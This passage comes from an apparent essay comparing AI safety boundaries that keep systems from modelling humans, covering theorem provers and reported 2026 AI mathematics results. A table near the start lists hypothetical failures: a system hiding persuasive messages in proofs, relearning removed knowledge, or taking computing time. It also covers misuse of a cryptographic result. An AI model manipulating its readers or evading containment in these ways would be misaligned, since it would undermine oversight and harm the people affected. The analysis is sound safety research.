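A task can pass the test and still be dangerous to automate, because a thorough search finds candidates that V wrongly accepts as well as real solutions. Suppose a search covers 10¹² transistor designs, ten of which meet the targets, and the simulator wrongly approves one bad design in a billion. It will approve about 1,000 bad designs along with the ten good ones, so only about 1% of the approved designs will work.

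Garrabrant hoped AI could become very good at problems of this kind and people could then use it to do science. He suggested that questions about how to build a quantum computer might become mathematical questions. He did not know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning.

### Which boundary covers which failure

Designers can combine boundaries so that one limits the damage when another fails.

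| Failure | Limiting outputs | Limiting training data | Limiting contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system hides a persuasive message in a valid proof | leaves less room for it | removes much of the necessary knowledge | removes that knowledge if the boundary holds |
| The system reads about people while in use | helps if it blocks web access | no help | helps if engineers keep monitoring |
| The system relearns what engineers removed | can restrict its sources | leaves it less to build on | has already failed |
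| The system takes computing time from a hospital | prevents it if the system cannot choose its computer | no help | no help, and may hide the harm from the system |
| The checker accepts a false proof | has already failed | little help | little help |
| People misuse a correct result | little help | no help | no help |

The best pairing is a narrow interface with strictly limited training data. A proof leaves a system free to choose names and lemmas, and a system with a detailed model of its readers might use that freedom to influence them. A system trained only on machine-generated theorems would have little information about how to do so. The narrow interface keeps out web pages, which the data boundary does not cover, and prevents accidents that a system with no people in its world model could not predict.

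Neither of the other boundaries does much about a faulty checker, which developers have to repair directly.

None of the three boundaries prevents people from misusing correct results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography among the fields in which OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra produced new results. Lattice cryptography protects messages with geometric problems that are thought to be hard for any computer. A pure theorem prover could in principle prove that some method solves one of those problems quickly. Even if the prover had no data about people in its training and no representation of secrets, the proof would be valid, and anyone who read it could use the method to read other people's messages. If the prover could output only "proved" or "not found", readers would learn that a fast attack existed but not how it worked, which is better but could still cause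 alarm or start a race to find the attack. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* notes that mathematical discoveries can have many applications, so responsible deployment matters beyond mathematics.

Combined boundaries also protect less than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because one cause can make them all fail. If each of the three failed in 10% of projects, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together in 0.1% of projects. But if commercial pressure led developers to abandon all three in 5% of projects, they would fail together at least 50 times as often.

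### The usefulness objection

Shah's main objection to avoiding human models is that it limits how useful a system can be. In his written comments on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, he argues that people want only a small fraction of the very large number of behaviours an AI system could have, and that each bit of information about what they want halves the number that remain. On this view, the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, but a system with that good an idea of what people want already understands people well.

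Suppose there are 1,024 possible transit designs and the city would be happy with only one. Identifying that design takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. A written brief that rules out seven-eighths of the designs supplies three of those bits and leaves 128 candidates. A system given only the brief has one chance in 128 of choosing correctly, and each further bit doubles that chance.

Shah applies the same reasoning to other safety methods. A general preference for low-impact plans supplies only a few bits. He argues that oracles, impact measures and similar proposals seem not to need human models only because their supporters argue for their safety, not their usefulness. He says tools with formal specifications might be an exception, though he expects these to have a ceiling too.

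The argument is much weaker when the task itself contains all the information needed to judge success. The rules of Go fully define winning, and any valid proof will do for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. The ceiling matters when people can't write down what they want, as with a pleasant station or a fair timetable.

Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. Under their approach, either people or systems without human models would have to translate useful tasks into well-specified tasks that do not depend on people. They note that explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. They also ask how anyone would use a system that had mastered theorem proving, or manufacturing with atomic precision, to bring about a good future. Access to a very powerful tool does not ensure that the future will reflect people's values.

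They conclude that developers should decide early whether to use human models at all, because modelling people is important to do very well if it is a good idea and best avoided completely if it is a bad one. The transit example counts somewhat against this all-or-nothing choice. A table of trips is a poor model of people, but it is enough to rule out many bad networks and would be of little use for manipulating anyone.

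Shah also doubts the strategy. He thinks developers could probably build AI without human models but would have little reason to stop there while others built more useful systems. He sees two possible exceptions, which are very strong global coordination and a single developer so far ahead that it could prevent others from building dangerous AI. In the second case, the AI would have to help without considering how society would react, so people would need to devise the plan themselves and use the AI for some narrow strength, such as inventing new technology. When the 2021 conversation turned from risks to whole plans, Shah guessed that a plan based on human oversight was more than 100 times as likely to work as one based on avoiding human models.

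Garrabrant answered a similar doubt with an imaginary world in which anyone who reversed one particular hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to undo, would gain unlimited computing power. An AI that knew only computer science could reverse it, and people could then run a safe design that had needed far too much computing power. He used the example to argue that the value of such an AI depends on facts about the world as well as facts about intelligence. Joe Collman, another participant, pointed out that even people with a decisive technological lead would still have to make later AI safe.

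### Feedback on results and on reasoning

The way people train a system can bring information about them into a task that otherwise has none. A theorem prover that receives only the checker's verdict gets at most one bit per attempt, and that bit depends on the statement and the proof. If a teacher instead marks each of 50 steps as good or bad, the marks can carry up to 50 bits per attempt, or 5 million over 100,000 attempts. Most of this information might be about mathematics, but if 1% reflected the teacher's taste, the prover would still receive 50,000 bits about the teacher.

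Garrabrant challenged Shah's view that the task matters more than the source of feedback, using the example of people teaching an AI to solve differential equations. Perhaps people have some general method for breaking down problems that has little to do with being human, even though they can't write it as a program. They could then teach the AI this method without passing on much about themselves. But in the proposals he and Shah were discussing, people also supervise how the AI reasons, and Garrabrant thought this would draw on much more of what makes them human.

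Shah said feedback on reasoning differs from feedback on results because there is no correct standard for good reasoning that is independent of human judgement. Feedback on reasoning therefore has to come from people and carries information about them. He said he had not appreciated this at the start, and provisionally accepted it for AI that works on physics.

Developers could remove the process feedback, but they would lose much of the reason for using these methods. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Shah observed that if the judge looked only at results, debate would become an ordinary two-player game of the kind AlphaZero learns. Neither man was enthusiastic about that version.

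Theorem proving partly avoids this problem, because Lean can give a prover feedback on every tactic without involving a person. But Lean checks only whether a step is valid. It doesn't show why the prover chose that step, which an overseer looking for dangerous reasoning would want to know.

Garrabrant also suggested that supervised problem-solving should work almost as well for physics if well-intentioned aliens replaced the people. If so, most of what the system needs from its teachers is not specific to humans. But human teachers can't easily provide that part alone. Shah thought it would be much easier for AI to learn general reasoning from people than to discover it through something like evolution, and in 2021 he would have bet against training good general scientific reasoning without human help. He granted that it was possible for particular problems, and gave the example of AlphaFold,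 DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

### Whether the choice of boundary needs human preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, has argued that many safety methods that seem to avoid human values need partial information about human preferences. For example, a rule that an AI should have little impact has to specify which changes count, because every action moves air, uses electricity and changes countless small things. Specifying them requires knowing that people care about a flooded street but not about the exact position of each raindrop.

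Hobson ran into this when he proposed asking a science-only AI to extract as much information as possible from an arbitrary lump of biochemicals, then immediately added that thermal noise should not count. The random motion of molecules contains an enormous amount of information. Nothing in chemistry makes that information less important than the structure of a brain, but people want to know about the brain.

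The three boundaries depend on similar judgements. Operators decide which side effects matter when they fix the timing of a prover's verdict but ignore the heat from its processor. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out facts related to biological weapons because people fear those weapons. An engineer decides how much detail about people is too much when he or she allows a model of electricity demand but forbids a model of one household's habits. Armstrong's point therefore also applies to the choice of boundary.

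The confined system can still work without a model of humans. Its designers can use their own preferences to write a short list of permitted outputs, and the system can obey the list without any idea of why they wrote it. The list does carry a few bits of information about what the designers wanted or feared, but for Go these are harmless. The problem grows with the task. A transit planner, for example, would need a long list of exceptions and weights to avoid everything its passengers would dislike. At some point, it would be easier to let the system learn about passengers than to finish the list.

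### General models and specialised provers in 2026

The usefulness objection would matter less if restricted systems could match general ones. Mathematics should suit restricted systems because programs can check the results. For most of 2026, specialised companies and general laboratories reported progress on research problems.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge that gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Specialised companies such as Harmonic, Axiom Math and Math Inc. were also recruiting mathematicians. By May, five leading journals had accepted articles that people had written based on proofs from Axiom's system, AxiomProver, according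 to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). AxiomProver takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and develops a proof, so it is specialised in what it does. Because it can read such problems, it has almost certainly learned from human text.

General models can also produce formal proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) tested language models that write Lean proofs on open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and reported significant results. These models are trained on broad data, and Lean strictly checks the proofs they write.

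OpenAI then published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it says resolves long-standing open problems or makes substantial progress on them. Scientific American reported that the key step in one result from Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result creative and elementary. The model apparently benefited greatly from mathematics that people had already written.

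The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI attributes them to an unreleased internal model and estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. According to thezvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, under the prompt, the model was meant to resolve each problem, even an open one.

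Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9% of the total, and the claimed full solutions roughly 6%. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the computing time would be about 32 hours for each of the 372 results instead of three.

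The best-supported result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spaced. The model's proof rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so there is little chance that it misstates the intended claim. They also report that a separate project has replicated the Lean check. This result is a poor guide to the cost of the others because it was an exception to OpenAI's usual procedure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people also edited the paper to make it more readable.

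The rest of the release needs more caution. Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, and Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet checked whether the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI provided prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Alex Townsend, a Cornell mathematician, told the site he expected people to find more errors. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, advised treating the claim about single prompts as unverified until others could use the model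 and replicate the results.

Even a valid certificate may not support the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

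Further claims followed on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain logical problems have no fast solution. OpenAI published the proof with Lean code, and two of the researchers who first proposed the hypothesis joined a group to examine it. The group stressed that taking part did not certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof of another claim, about the quantum theories that underlie particle physics, while a committee of physicists examined it.

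### The price of restriction in mathematics

These results give a rough estimate of how much is lost under one kind of action interface. If OpenAI had allowed only proofs with a complete Lean certificate to leave its systems, it would have held back 58% of the October results, based on the release as it stood when Leech and colleagues examined it. Some of those results may be correct and important. But the rule would also have blocked the three withdrawn manuscripts, which, according to thezvi, belonged to a group without Lean proofs. The share held back should fall as models get better at formalising their own work.

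A proof may pass the checker without giving mathematicians an explanation. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of the October papers so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. A narrow interface would make this worse by removing the prose around the proof. To explain its proofs well, a system would need some information about people, namely what readers find difficult.

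The loss from strictly limiting training data is much harder to estimate. Minimo proved elementary theorems and AlphaGeometry solved olympiad problems, while developers of general models now claim results on famous open questions. The gap is very large, but the systems also differ in size, date and computing power. OpenAI did not describe its model's training data when it announced the October results. No laboratory appears to have spent a comparable amount on a pure theorem prover, so nobody knows how far one could get. AlphaGeometry outperformed GPT-4 in 2024, which shows that a restricted system can do better when its developers find a good source of synthetic problems.

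The gap also doesn't show which human text made the difference. Astra used ideas from mathematical papers, and a system trained only on such papers might have found them too. That system would learn something about how mathematicians write and what interests them, but far less about people than a model that had read novels, court records and private arguments. A useful experiment would train four models with the same computing power, one each on machine-generated theorems, human-written formal proofs, mathematical papers and general text. Comparing their scores on the same unpublished problems would show how much each restriction reduces performance. If most of the benefit comes from the mathematical papers, developers could exclude most text about people with only a modest loss in performance.

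For now, developers have little commercial reason to find out. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of an October result at very roughly $100 to $1,000, and the company can sell the same kind of model to people who want help with software or letters. A pure theorem prover would have to repay its whole development cost through mathematics. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field, since a program can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a transit system is good.
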